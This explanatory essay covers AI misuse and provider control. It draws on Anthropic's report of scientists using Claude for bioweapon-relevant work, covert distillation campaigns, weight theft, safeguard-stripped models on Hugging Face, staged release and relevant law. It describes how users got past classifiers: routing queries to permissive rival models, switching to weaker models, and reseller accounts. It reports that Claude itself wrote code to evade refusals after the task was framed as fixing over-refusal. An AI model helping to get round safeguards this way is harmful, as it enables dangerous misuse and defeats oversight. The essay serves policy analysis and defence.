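A provider can fix only the failures it notices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. None of them used a Fable or Mythos model.

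The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make a virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations.

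The platform's operator returned within days and then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these models mostly saved the researcher clerical effort.

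The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. One customer of an account reseller used a strong model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins and met few obstacles, because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to restrict experts' research on new compounds.

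Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably tell a drug researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same questions, so the safest way to offer advanced biology is to verify who the users are. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it runs such verification programmes, and outsiders can't check the cases in its report. But the report is easier to believe because it includes details that embarrass Anthropic, such as the operator's quick return.

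The cases also show that a ban is a small penalty for some users, who can simply open a new account. The price of that account is the equivalent of the removal cost for equipment. Identity checks raise the price, but a user can borrow somebody else's identity. In a separate case, criminals used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Closing an account doesn't undo the help its user has already received. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work offline.

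### How a provider can lose control

#### Theft of the weights

Someone who stole a hosted model's weights would leave the classifiers, identity checks and monitoring behind, and could cheaply remove the safety training.

The size of a model's weights gives the provider some protection. A hosted model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) would take about three hours to send at one gigabit per second, but 13 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits give security staff time to notice a theft, but they don't stop an employee who can carry a drive out of the building.

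A provider has to prevent every attempt to steal a model's weights, because a single theft could be as irreversible as a deliberate release. But the thief might keep the weights secret, so the model would reach fewer people than a published one.

#### Copying abilities through answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and many developers legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic reports that seven laboratories based in China have covertly distilled Claude since February 2026. It says the largest campaign, by the technology company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

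At its peak, this campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. Few human customers use an account that heavily. But Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. An account with so few requests looks ordinary on its own, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a whole network of accounts.

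Distilling Claude does not reproduce its weights, and the new model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. This is apparently because better general reasoning also makes a model better at dangerous tasks.

Moonshot and Z.AI, both among the companies Anthropic accuses, publish model weights. Skills that Anthropic offers only behind classifiers may therefore end up, at least partly, in files anyone can download. It is unclear how much of these models' ability came from Claude, and Anthropic competes with both companies.

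Strong safeguards helped Anthropic protect Fable in one campaign. Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to other sources, an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

#### Competitors and changes of policy

The scientists' platform and Z.AI both responded to Claude's refusals by going to a less careful company. A provider's safeguards therefore protect the public only while no rival offers the same help with fewer restrictions. A rival that hosts its model can still tighten the rules, but nobody can tighten them for an open-weight model once it offers the same help.

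A provider can also relax its own safeguards. Anthropic first gave its Mythos-class model only to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider use. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime and doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, so the change was not necessarily reckless. But customers, investors or new management could press a provider to loosen its rules without any such improvement. A provider could switch off a classifier as quickly as the Justice Department ended criminal cases over diesel trucks, which it did with one memo.

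### Cloud companies and download sites

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies still have some influence over who uses them. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check customers' identities, refuse to serve them or cut them off. These controls matter most for models too large to run on a home computer, such as Kimi K3.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. Such rules are suited to detecting large training runs, but removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that it looks to the cloud company like any other small job. To identify it, the company would have to inspect its customers' files, including the hospital records and private code that many of them process.

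Cloud companies also run open-weight models for customers and can add filters and monitoring, much as Anthropic does for Claude. A customer who dislikes the filters can rent chips from the same company and run the model unfiltered.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face can spread a model without running it, because its users can download the weights. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer magazine article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. Many more remained at the time of the article.

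The figure is only a rough measure of the danger. A tag does not prove that the safeguards are gone, several entries may be versions of one model, and many of the models may be too weak to help with anything serious. A search by tag also misses stripped models whose creators did not label them. At least some stripped models are capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which one leading open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version of that model without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

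The site's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. It does not clearly cover a model whose refusals have been removed, since the person who removed them may not have intended any of those uses. One developer of software for removing safeguards told Transformer that the result is simply a model that answers questions.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a model that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted other models without safeguards from the same person, as well as other people's models with similar advertising. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

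Stricter removal of models stripped of their safeguards would be worthwhile because it would make them harder to get, even though copies would survive elsewhere. A beginner who can't find one on a well-known site has to search less familiar sites and risk downloading malware. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but this is different from distributing the results to everybody.

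A large company with a reputation to protect is easier to influence than thousands of anonymous uploaders. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make the site more responsive to pressure, because Nvidia has much more to lose from a scandal than a small website does. But a clear policy against models stripped of their safeguards would also affect researchers, who need such models to study how safeguards fail. The site could require researchers to identify themselves before downloading these models. Some uploaders already make users accept conditions before downloading, though that alone will not deter a criminal.

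### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns how people use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the weights of a small version in February and of the full version in November.

Anthropic has done something similar without publishing any weights. It first gave access to a small group of organisations that defend important software, later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, and now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2. If a customer is careless, an outsider may get access to the model until Anthropic closes the account. If customers held the weights, the outsider could copy them, and Anthropic would have no way to revoke the copy.

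A developer can host a model for a few months before publishing its weights. During that time, outside testers can look for dangerous abilities, and the developer can correct what they find or decide not to publish. Companies also get time to repair any of their software that the model can attack. These benefits shrink if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

### Tracing where a model came from

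Download sites often ask uploaders to name the model they started from, but an uploader can leave this out or lie. A site can instead compare the weights. If *a* and *b* are the lists of weights in two models of the same design, one measure of their similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each weight in one model by the matching weight in the other and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of the weights. Identical models score 1, and separately trained models score close to 0. Light fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a model and its altered copy score almost 1.

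Unlike an exact fingerprint, this measure still works after small changes. It can fail if someone rearranges a network's units, which doesn't change the network's answers, so a careful test has to match up the units before comparing them.

A site that had removed a stripped model could use such a test to find slightly altered copies. The test would not identify stripped models in general, since a clinic's harmless adaptation also scores almost 1 against the original. To find those, the site would have to check how each model responds to harmful requests. Comparing weights does not reveal distillation either, because the new model has weights of its own. Anthropic had to rely on account records and the pattern of requests to detect it.

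Even if a modified model is traced perfectly to its original, the trace doesn't identify the person who modified it, so there is nobody to penalise if that person used a false name.

### The law in late 2026

The main laws fall more heavily on large developers and hosts than on people who strip models.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | Duties since August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
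| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations | Report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish safety plans that cover theft of weights | In effect since January 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Websites that host users' material | Provide a way to report illegal content, and act on reports | Fully in effect since February 2024 |
| US Take It Down Act | Websites that publish users' material | Remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | Duty on websites since May 2026 |
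| US export controls | Companies that give foreigners access to controlled technology | Obtain permission or cut off access | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted on 30 June 2026 |

The EU AI Act exempts developers of smaller open models from some paperwork. Developers of models above the threshold don't get this exemption, and they must assess and reduce their models' risks whether they host the models or publish the weights. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but only the provider of a hosted model can fully obey such an order.

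The EU's AI Act hardly reaches people who strip safeguards from models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens uses about one fifteen-millionth of the original computing power. A threshold low enough to cover such changes would also burden clinics and students who adapt models.

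The two laws on websites concern illegal content. They help victims of fake sexual images get them taken down, but a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests is not usually illegal in itself, so Hugging Face largely decides for itself whether to host one.

American export controls were the fastest of these laws. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The order worked because Anthropic could turn the models off. Export rules generally exclude technology that is already public.

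Governments also have reasons not to restrict open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States. A country that banned its developers from publishing weights would lose some benefits of openness, and its citizens could still download models from abroad.
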